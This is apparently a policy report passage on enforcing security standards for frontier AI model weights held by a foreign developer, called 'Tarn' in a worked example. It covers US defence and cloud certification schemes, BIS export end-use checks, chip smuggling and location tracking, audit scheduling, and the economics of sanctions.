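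### Defence contracts and CMMC

Many defence suppliers hold sensitive documents, such as engineering drawings, but never see classified ones. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to protect this material and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Contractors must repeat the clause in any subcontract that involves the material or operationally critical support, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Contracts only for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

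For years, the Pentagon largely took suppliers' word that they complied. After a 2019 audit found that many did not do so consistently, it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes three levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
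|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon, every three years |

A private body, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessors. The Pentagon inspects an assessor's computer systems before the assessor can certify anyone. The same rule would be sensible for Tarn's auditor, which will hold a description of Tarn's defences.

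The Pentagon has about 200,000 suppliers, and GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors. Senior officials could issue waivers, but too many waivers would defeat the purpose of the assessments. An AI scheme would cover far fewer companies, but assessors who understand model weights are probably also rarer.

Canada is introducing a similar scheme for its defence suppliers. Its three levels have 13, 98 and more than 130 requirements. According to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026), a company can for now bid without certification but may lose the contract if it is still uncertified when the contract is due to be signed.

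American suppliers can also have to pay large sums for poor security after winning a contract, even if nobody has stolen anything. In November 2026, two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations about their security between 2018 and 2024. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that the companies had claimed payment while knowing that they did not meet the requirements, submitted inaccurate self-assessments, and stored defence information with a cloud provider without making sure the provider was secure enough. The False Claims Act penalises false claims for government money, which gives the government leverage over companies it has paid, but Tarn is not one of them.

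### Why the Pentagon suspended outside certification

The Pentagon planned to start requiring outside certification widely on 10 November 2026, but suspended the plan on 13 July. In its notice *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Officials also had to remove the certification requirements from existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026). The underlying security rules still apply, but the Pentagon now relies on companies' self-assessments and a few assessments of its own.

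Estimates of the cost vary widely. In 2021, the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration has since estimated that certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). One five-person company told Congress that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs.

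Part of the problem is that officials label too much information as sensitive, or label it unclearly. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that companies end up securing whole systems when only a small part of the data needs protection. One manufacturer said she cannot black out the sensitive parts of a drawing before sending it for heat treatment, because the subcontractor needs the details. What to protect would be clearer under an AI standard, since a developer knows which files contain its model's weights.

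The Pentagon asked for comments and got more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Yet in a survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, 78% of respondents already had outside certification or were still working towards it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 23% of the main contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin has an interest in these results, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to answer. Still, a large customer can evidently keep a requirement in force for a while after the government drops it.

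### FedRAMP's new rules

Until recently, a cloud company usually needed a federal agency to sponsor it for FedRAMP certification, and a sponsor was hard to find for a company with no federal customers. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, companies can apply directly or go through an agency that has already authorised their service.

The rules set out four classes. Companies can use a newer type of certification, called 20x, which relies heavily on automated checks:

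| Class | Outside assessment | Automated checks for each security indicator | Past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Optional, but the company must have passed another recognised review in the past year | Optional | Optional |
| B | Within the previous three months | At least one, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Within the previous three months | At least two | Six months |
| D | Within the previous three months | At least four | 18 months |

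A new service that does not yet have past results can promise to collect them. Applications for 20x under the new rules opened on 4 July 2026. Companies using the older type, which is based on the NIST catalogue of controls, must follow the new rules from January 2027.

Automated checks address one complaint about CMMC. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants its replacement to depend less on how a company looks on a single day. An automated check could continuously measure the data leaving Tarn's research tools, while an inspector who came every three years would probably miss a leak.

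FedRAMP holds the cloud company responsible for everything in its application, including information that an assessor or other outside firm supplied. A company that wants to give up its certification or move to a lower class should give its customers 120 days' notice, because federal agencies may depend on the service. That dependence also makes it harder for the government to cut off a company that fails.

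For AI, the main gap in FedRAMP is that it certifies the cloud service but not the laboratory where the developer trained the model. Mitch and colleagues note that models from OpenAI and Anthropic reach federal agencies through approved clouds, but that the full set of controls does not apply to the developers' internal systems. A thief who could not get into the government's cloud could therefore try to steal the same weights from the developer.

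### Contract terms for AI developers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law enacted in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems that the Pentagon acquires, and then to make contractors that develop, store or host those systems follow it. The framework must cover model weights, training data, source code and methods.

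Section 1513 calls for more protection where theft or tampering would do more damage, and gives priority to the most capable systems. The highest level of security must be similar to that of the government's national security systems. But the Secretary must also weigh the benefits of the requirements against any slowdown in AI development. A contractor that finds the requirements too strict can therefore cite the law when asking for weaker ones.

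The law required the Pentagon to report its progress to Congress by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing the framework. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework by early December. Congress also told the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible, but less than seven months later the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside certification.

As an interim step, two senators have proposed S. 5601, which would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of model weights, and to recertify that information at least every 90 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company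 that has. The bill does not set a minimum standard, so a supplier could comply by accurately describing weak security. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

Other new terms protect the government's data or its control over the model. Since October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has had a contract clause for language models that handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must pass some of the clause's duties on to subcontractors and remain responsible even if they do not control the underlying model. The Pentagon has decided that AI services used to write its proprietary software must let officials audit and monitor their use, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports.

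Contracts can also depend on matters unrelated to security. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system the agencies rely on. A developer might pay for excellent security and still lose a contract over how the military uses its model, as Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work suggests. Such terms make security spending a less reliable way to win government contracts.

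### Land, laboratory computers and health data

In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites where companies could build data centres for advanced AI. Companies applying for a site had to explain how they would protect the buildings, networks and data. President Trump revoked the order that July. His replacement order still offered federal land but focused on faster permits. Agencies can still put security terms in their leases, but the terms may differ between agencies.

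The Energy Department's national laboratories let outside researchers use their supercomputers after reviewing each project and confirming users' identities. Many foreign nationals need further approval. In November 2025, Trump told the department to set security standards for outside partners in its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI for scientific research. The laboratories can close an account quickly, but they share their machines among many projects, so a large developer could not move its main training work there.

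Health data comes with stricter terms. Since January 2025, researchers who want restricted genetic data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have had to attest that their systems meet NIST 800-171, the standard on which level 2 of CMMC is based. That year NIH also told researchers not to share generative AI models trained on the data, or keep them after the project ended, because a model might reveal information about the people whose data was used. This is a rare case of a data owner controlling what happens to a model's weights. The restriction applies only to models trained on that data, which developers of general-purpose models can do without.

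### RAND's proposal for federal use

Mitch and colleagues propose a scheme called SecureAI, which would extend FedRAMP from cloud services to the developers whose models agencies use. The White House budget office would create it through a policy memo, and a new clause in federal contracts would make it binding. This would be quicker than passing a law.

A FedRAMP office would first decide how much security the developer needed. The developer would write a security plan and choose an accredited assessor to test its defences. If the developer passed, agencies could use its models for a set period, such as two years, while it kept scanning for weaknesses and reporting incidents. If it failed to fix a problem, the office could bar it from new federal work or cancel its authorisation.

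The required security would depend on the government's data:

| Tier | Example of the data | Equivalent RAND security level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret intelligence | SL5 |

These tiers make sense for protecting an agency from a tampered model, but much less sense for preventing theft. If Tarn sold the same model to a personnel office and an intelligence agency, its weights would be equally dangerous if stolen from Tarn, but the personnel office would ask for much weaker protection. Section 1513 is better on this point because it accounts for the damage a theft could do. SecureAI could do the same by setting a minimum of SL3 for any highly capable model, whatever the agency used it for.

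The High tier would be hard to apply soon, because the group drafting the SL5 standard aims to have developers ready for it only by 2028 or 2029. Until then, intelligence agencies would have to do without commercial models for their most secret work or accept weaker security.

Mitch and colleagues compare SecureAI with three alternatives. The ratings are their own judgement, since none of the schemes exists:

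| Approach | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards fixed by law | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Light |

### Would developers refuse?

Developers might refuse to take part in SecureAI if the contracts are worth too little. In 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. If a developer made a 20% profit on the full amount, it would earn $40 million, enough to pay for one year of the SL4 security team in Tarn's example. A developer that needed the team only to satisfy the Pentagon would probably turn down the contract.

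Many developers want a good security team anyway, to protect their own investment, so the extra cost of qualifying may be much lower. Certification can also help developers win other customers. Three-quarters of the companies in Redspin's survey saw value in CMMC certification beyond eligibility for contracts.

The government may also soften its requirements to keep developers interested. The Pentagon's suspension of CMMC is a warning, but it acted mainly to help small firms. An AI scheme would have a better chance of surviving the same complaint because the developers with the most valuable weights are not small. Even if certification cost Tarn $593,800, the highest estimate for a small firm, that would be about $1,500 for each of its 400 employees, compared with almost $40,000 at the five-person company. Tarn's certification would probably cost more than this estimate, but still only a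 small fraction of the $350 million it spends on rent each year.

The greater danger for an AI scheme is that the government will need the developer. If only three or four companies make models good enough for an intelligence agency, each can ask for an exception, and the agency will want to grant it. The CMMC suspension suggests that officials might give up independent checking first. They dropped most of it but kept all 110 security requirements for controlled information, which lets them say that standards have not changed. For AI, the law or the contract should therefore protect the outside audit at least as firmly as the list of security measures, and the agency that wants the model should not grant the exceptions.

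American contracts offer little leverage over Tarn, but Tarn's own government could be a useful customer. It can put conditions in a contract without an AI security law, and so can other governments that might buy from Tarn. They could all ask for the same certificate that BIS requires for chips, so Tarn would need only one audit.

If these governments together offered Tarn $100 million of work a year at a 20% profit, Tarn would stand to lose $20 million a year on top of the $60 million it would cost to replace its American chips. It might then accept a standard costing up to $80 million a year, close to the maximum of $81 million that the danger to outsiders could justify.

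## Auditing recipients abroad

If BIS and several foreign governments rely on one security certificate, a careless audit of Tarn could mislead all of them. BIS should get Tarn to agree to inspections before the chips arrive, since Tarn will have much less reason to agree afterwards.

### Six rights to write into the agreement

| Right | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to every site that holds weights | Missing guards, weights on the wrong machines | Anything Tarn can tidy away before the visit |
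| Records kept for a set period | Who opened the weights, how much data left | Events that nobody logged, logs that somebody altered |
| A yearly outside assessment | Whether defences hold when experts test them | Lapses between assessments |
| Chip counts | Chips that someone has stolen, sold or moved | Who uses the chips, whether the weights are safe |
| Incident reports | Break-ins that Tarn knows about | Thefts that Tarn has not noticed or wants to hide |
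| The host government's consent to inspectors | Whether inspectors can work without interference | Theft by that government |

The value of a site visit depends on how much notice Tarn gets. An engineer could delete a stray copy of the weights from a laptop within minutes of hearing about an inspection, but Tarn could not build a separate network for its researchers in a day. Inspectors who gave 24 hours' notice would still catch most problems with buildings and networks.

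Records let auditors look further back. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, US rules already require foreign recipients of controlled goods to keep records, usually for five years, and to show them to BIS. Those records are mostly invoices, air waybills and customs declarations. For Tarn, the agreement should also require logs of who used the weights and how much data left each site. A thief copying the weights at 63 kilobytes per second would need six months, so if Tarn kept logs for only 90 days, they would show only half of the theft.

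Counting chips takes little work because inspectors can check a sample. Suppose 500 of the data centre's 20,000 chips are missing. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 92% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.975<sup>100</sup>). The inspectors have to choose the numbers themselves and see the chips the same day, or the operator could borrow replacements.

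Tarn cannot consent to an inspection on its government's behalf. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to press governments that block inspections by putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company harder. If the government still prevents the check 60 days later, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the stricter Entity List. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Such threats may get an inspector into a warehouse to look at chips, but for a visit to Tarn's laboratory, BIS should settle in advance who may enter and what equipment they may bring.

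### When organisations check themselves

Letting Tarn attest to its own security would be much simpler than auditing it. The Pentagon let contractors that held its sensitive documents do this, and they reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The Secretary of Defense then requested an audit, which the DoD Office of Inspector General published as *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

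The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate the contracts of only nine, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). MeriTalk's account differs slightly, as it reports that they found weaknesses at ten contractors. Some contractors did not use multi-factor login, which even RAND's SL1 includes, and some did not properly document or track incidents. The Pentagon had no process for verifying that contractors complied.

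These companies are too few to establish a failure rate for the Pentagon's 200,000 suppliers. But they had promised to protect the information, and the Pentagon learned that some were failing to do so only when someone checked.

The inspector general suggested putting a right to audit in contracts. Nearly six years later, in May 2025, two of the audit's recommendations were still open, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. The Pentagon had since introduced new cyber security assessments, but they did not apply to existing contracts. The office's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* warned that weaknesses at research contractors could therefore go undetected.

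Audits of health data security offer a larger sample. US law requires hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them to analyse and manage their security risks. In 2016 and 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audited 166 health organisations and 41 of their contractors on selected parts of the rules. According to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR HIPAA Audit Report Highlights Risk Management Shortcomings* (2020), 94% of the health organisations and 88% of the contractors failed to manage their risks properly. HHS (2020) reported that most had also failed to analyse them.

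Almost all of these organisations fell short, even though they faced legal penalties for neglect. Failing this test does not mean that an organisation lost data, and a small clinic has far less money for security than Tarn. The HHS Office for Civil Rights has promised to report on a newer round of audits, for 2024 and 2025, once it completes them.

Outside checks can fail too. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) found that payment card scanners certified flawed sites. They built an online shop with flaws they could switch on and off, then had commercial scanning services test it from outside. Because they had planted the flaws, they knew what each service should have detected.

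BIS could test Tarn's auditor the same way. It could set up a small network with a dummy file of weights, plant 20 lapses and ask the auditor to assess it. If the auditor found only 10, it would need better methods, or BIS would need to replace it. After an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many lapses the auditor missed.

### How BIS checks buyers overseas

BIS calls its overseas inspections end-use checks. It does some before approving an export, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and most after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. In a typical visit, according to Diaz Trade Law, the company first gets a letter, usually from the US embassy, that lists the transactions BIS is interested in and requests an appointment. An officer then meets the staff, goes through the paperwork and asks to see the goods.

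This is a reasonable way to find out whether a machine tool has gone to a weapons factory. But BIS would learn very little about Tarn's security from it, because the officer comes to confirm a sale and Tarn would have had time to prepare.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The year before, it completed just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to a bill amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

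Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the 2025 checks, or some 1,620. According to the amendment, there were only 11 such officers that year, so each averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week. At that pace, an officer can count servers but has no time to study a developer's access controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* still lists 11 officer positions, with only one in South-East Asia. That officer, in Singapore, is also the contact for Malaysia and Australia. BIS's head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. The web page may be out of date, or his figure may include other staff. He asked for enough money to have 65 officials overseas and to increase the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669.

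More officers would help, but BIS has also failed to follow up on some of the checks it selected. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 shipments for checks after delivery, out of 9.3 million exports. Ninety-nine of those checks stayed open in its records for months or years, including 23 that officers had never done. In 13 other cases, staff failed to put companies with bad results on a watch list. BIS managers learned about the overdue and missing checks only from the auditors.

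A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), reviewed 157 checks meant to catch goods on their way to Russia and Belarus. It found that 111 of the files (71%) lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. BIS staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven checks they could not find even the officer's report. Supervisors therefore had not seen all the photographs and invoices when they decided whether a buyer had passed.

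BIS reasonably objected that most American exports are harmless or outside its authority, so the share it checks is a poor measure of the danger. It also pointed out that in almost 20% of the Russia-related checks, officers found signs of a violation or could not complete the visit. The State Department, which checks arms exports, had unfavourable results in just under a third of the cases it closed in 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Both agencies pick suspicious cases, so neither figure estimates the rate among buyers in general.

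BIS also refused to work out how many checks would be enough, because it feared that a fixed target would make officers rush. That argument is much weaker for AI developers. BIS has to choose among millions of shipments, whereas the clause proposed for Tarn's data centre applies only to developers with more computing power than about 5,050 H100s, and there are few enough of these developers to audit them all.

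### Smugglers and companies that vanish

Smugglers evade end-use checks by keeping the real buyer off the paperwork. IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. He says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

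The largest known case became public in March 2026. Prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. In a November 2025 case, the Justice Department brought charges over chips that allegedly travelled through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

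If an officer visits a front company soon after delivery, the servers may still be there and everything may seem in order, but nobody may be there by the time of a later visit. In one check that the inspector general reviewed, a company that had supposedly received goods in Hong Kong ignored BIS's request and turned out to have no premises there. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but BIS staff never nominated it, which they blamed on staff turnover.

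Acting on suspicions about a real company can also take a long time. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. About a year later, Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List with six other companies from the region.

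People inside a smuggling network know things that no inspector would see. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, cites at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. A similar reward could work for security lapses, since Tarn's engineers would know about a stray copy of the weights long before an auditor did. The agreement would have to forbid Tarn from punishing anyone who reported a lapse.

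Tarn would make a poor front company because it has customers, 400 employees and a data centre that draws 30 megawatts. BIS should worry more about an unknown firm that passes a security audit at a small showcase site and then orders thousands of chips for another site. To prevent this, the certificate should state where the chips will go, and inspectors should count them there.

### Tracking chips by their signals

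Some chips can now help to prove where they are. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the round trip takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

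A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network congestion might have caused the delay. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all. BIS would know that the chip had stopped replying, but not whether it was being shipped to China or waiting for repair. Location checks therefore work best together with physical counts, which can resolve the doubtful cases.

Nvidia's version is called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia makes each year.

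TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia. It works on H100-generation chips, but it can cryptographically prove a chip's identity only in the two newer generations. If Tarn's chips are H100s, Nvidia would have weaker evidence that a reading came from the right chip. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

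Nvidia would be checking its own customers, so it would have the same conflict of interest as a data centre that earns rent from Tarn. BIS could reduce the problem by running some of the trusted servers itself.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026.

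Congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the same annual defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's own requirement now makes that objection harder to defend.

#### What location leaves out

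Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it, which is why BIS wrote a separate rule on remote access.

Verifying where chips are doesn't show whether model weights are safe. If an employee copied the one terabyte of weights to a portable drive and walked out, all 20,000 of Tarn's chips would still correctly report that they were in the right data centre. Even a log of each token the chips process, like the one G42 plans, might not record the copying, because it happens on the storage system.

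A government that passes the Chip Security Act will be better able to stop chip smuggling, but it would still need someone to examine the access logs for Tarn's weights, test the output limits and find out how many copies exist. It could easily conclude that the Act has dealt with AI security abroad and skip these checks.

### How often to audit

Suppose BIS audits a third of recipients each year, and an audit has a 90% chance of finding a serious lapse if there is one. A recipient with a serious lapse has a 30% chance of being caught in any one year (1/3 × 0.9). The chance of catching it over several years depends on how BIS chooses whom to audit.

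If BIS audits a new random third of recipients each year, a violator has a 70% chance of escaping detection each year and a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of escaping for three years. If BIS instead audits every recipient once in a fixed three-year cycle, only the 10% of violators that auditors miss go undetected.

| Share of serious lapses still undetected | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
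|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Fixed three-year cycle | 70% | 40% | 10% |

Random selection does worse because BIS would audit some recipients twice and others never. About 30% of recipients would go all three years without an audit, and they would account for most of the remaining lapses.

These figures depend on recipients behaving the same way under both systems, which they probably would not. If auditors visit Tarn in January 2027 on a fixed cycle, Tarn knows they will not return until January 2030. It could dismiss its $9.6 million-a-year security team after the visit and hire a new one six months before the next. That would save $24 million and leave the weights poorly protected for 30 months, and the auditors might still find everything in order. The FBI's usual three-year cycle has the same weakness.

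The fixed cycle leaves fewer lapses undetected than random selection as long as its audits still find at least 66% of them, so preparation would have to help recipients a lot before random selection became the better choice. Good records help keep the detection rate above 66%, because an auditor who can read three years of logs may notice that nobody was reviewing them for most of that time. Tarn would also find it harder to fake the logs than to hire some guards.

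BIS could use both. Tarn's certificate already requires a yearly audit, and BIS could add surprise visits to a random third of recipients each year. Suppose the yearly audit finds only 60% of serious lapses, because Tarn knows when it is coming, while a surprise visit still finds 90%. With a one-in-three chance of a visit, Tarn would have a 70% chance of hiding a lapse from the surprise visits in one year. Its chance of hiding the lapse from the audit as well would be 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, falling to about 2% over three years.

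That 2% is too optimistic if auditors keep missing the same things. An audit team that never asks about engineers' home computers will still miss a copy there in the third year. This is another reason to change auditors every few years and to use planted lapses to learn what auditors overlook.

Surprise visits are also harder to arrange abroad, where BIS now usually writes to ask for an appointment. The accredited body that audits Tarn could keep a few inspectors in the region who already have visas and the host government's permission. The agreement could then limit notice to 24 hours. An inspector who could not get in by the deadline would report a failed audit.

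## Sanctions that recipients believe

An auditor who finds a copy of Tarn's weights on an engineer's laptop can only report it. BIS then has to respond, and Tarn will spend money on security only if it expects that response. Few people would believe a threat to cut Tarn off permanently over one laptop, so BIS also needs milder sanctions that it would be willing to use.

### From a correction plan to a trade ban

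Mitch and colleagues sort enforcement into three types: penalties such as fines, the loss of benefits a company already has, and public disclosure of its failures. Most of the useful steps against a foreign developer involve lost benefits.

| Step | What it would mean for Tarn | Who can impose it | RAND's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | A deadline for fixing each problem | The administrator, under the contract | None (it comes before punishment) |
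| Closer supervision | More frequent audits | The administrator, under the contract | None |
| Freeze on new supply | No additional chips | BIS, by withholding licences | Lost benefit |
| Suspension | No training runs | The data centre, when BIS or the administrator tells it to | Lost benefit |
| Revocation | No certificate and no rented chips | BIS, through the administrator and the data centre | Lost benefit |
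| Fine | A payment or a forfeited deposit | BIS for breaches of export law, the data centre under the contract | Penalty |
| Public naming | Customers learn that Tarn failed | BIS | Public disclosure |
| Trade listing | Suppliers need a licence to send Tarn goods covered by US export rules | A US interagency committee | Penalty and lost benefit |

Most cases should end at the first or second step. Mitch and colleagues found that American regimes punish sparingly, mainly for serious, repeated or wilful breaches. Health-care companies, chemical plants and federal cloud providers usually get a chance to fix problems under a plan that sets out specific repairs and dates.

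The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not publish graduated penalties for the data centres it planned to approve in 2025. The companies running them had to tell BIS whenever they stopped meeting a requirement, and if they failed to comply they could lose their approval in one country or worldwide, their chip allocations or their export licences. A company that was short of one night guard could not tell whether reporting it would lead to a phone call or the loss of its worldwide approval, so it would have been safer to say nothing.

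Fines are hard to collect from a company with no American assets. Tarn could instead pay a deposit, say $20 million, into an account abroad when it signs the contract, and lose some of it for each serious breach.

Public naming works best when customers can leave. The US health department lists every breach of health records that affects more than 500 people on a website that critics call the "wall of shame". Naming Tarn could also help thieves, so BIS should announce that it has suspended the certificate but keep the details of the weakness secret until Tarn has fixed it.

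Adding a company to the Entity List is a poor punishment for carelessness. Once listed, Tarn would have little left to lose and a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. BIS should reserve listing for companies that resell chips illegally, help a thief or lie to inspectors.

### When compliance pays

A recipient has a financial reason to comply when

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that an auditor detects a breach in a given year, q is the chance that a detected breach leads to punishment, L is the recipient's loss from the punishment, and C is the yearly cost of complying.

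Suppose p is 0.3, the figure worked out earlier for auditing a third of recipients each year. Losing American chips for a little over three years would cost Tarn about $200 million, and meeting a strict standard costs it $50 million a year. If BIS punishes half the breaches it detects (q = 50%), the expected punishment is 0.3 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $30 million, and Tarn saves money by cheating. If BIS punishes 90% of them, the expected punishment is $54 million, and Tarn should comply. The expected punishment equals the cost of complying when q is about 83%.

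Better auditing lowers the q that BIS needs. Under the earlier assumptions, a yearly audit combined with surprise visits to a third of recipients would raise p to about 0.72. The table also includes a milder punishment, the loss of American chips for one year, and a cheaper standard that costs as much as the smallest SL3 security team.

| Yearly cost of complying | Loss from punishment | Lowest q that works if p = 0.3 | Lowest q that works if p = 0.72 |
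|---|---|---|---|
| $9.6 million | $60 million | 53% | 22% |
| $9.6 million | $200 million | 16% | 7% |
| $50 million | $60 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| $50 million | $200 million | 83% | 35% |

BIS can therefore enforce a moderate standard with moderate sanctions. A one-year cut-off would not be enough to enforce the strict standard, even if BIS punished every breach that auditors detected, because auditors would still miss too many breaches.

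Among other things, the formula leaves out what Tarn gains from good security even if nobody checks. If Tarn has a 10% chance each year of losing weights worth $200 million to it, and the $50 million halves that chance, Tarn saves $10 million a year in expected losses. Complying then really costs $40 million, and q needs to exceed only 67%.

Delay, by contrast, weakens the deterrent. A company short of cash might discount future losses by 20% a year, so a $200 million loss three years away would count as about $116 million today. Avoiding the sanction would then be worth only $35 million to the company, even if punishment were certain after detection.

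Wrongful sanctions are unfair to the company, and they also weaken other companies' reason to comply. If a company that complies still has a 5% chance each year of a false finding that costs it $200 million, it expects to lose $10 million a year. With q at 90%, Tarn's expected loss from sanctions would then be only $44 million higher if it cheated than if it complied, which is less than the $50 million it would save by cheating.

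Tarn has to act on its own guesses about p and q. If BIS punishes nine breaches out of ten but never publishes the results, Tarn may assume it punishes only two.

### Why detected breaches go unpunished

The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, shows how quickly a government can withdraw a severe sanction. ZTE had admitted breaking US export law and then misled officials about disciplining the employees responsible. In April 2018 BIS barred it from receiving American goods for seven years. Within weeks, ZTE stopped its main operations. President Trump then said he wanted to get the company back into business, citing lost jobs in China and the many parts ZTE bought from American companies. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, placed another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

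ZTE's punishment was substantial, but companies watching the case would learn that a seven-year ban might last three months if their suppliers and governments had enough influence.

Lost revenue is a weaker obstacle to cutting off Tarn's chips than to cutting off its computing power, because losing Tarn would barely affect Nvidia's revenue, while the data centre would lose $29 million in rent each month. The data centre may also have debts. Dechert advises lenders to include rights to information, and remedies if licensing problems arise, in their loan agreements. A bank with such rights might press the data centre to make sure Tarn meets the security standards, but it might also press BIS not to suspend a tenant whose rent repays the loan.

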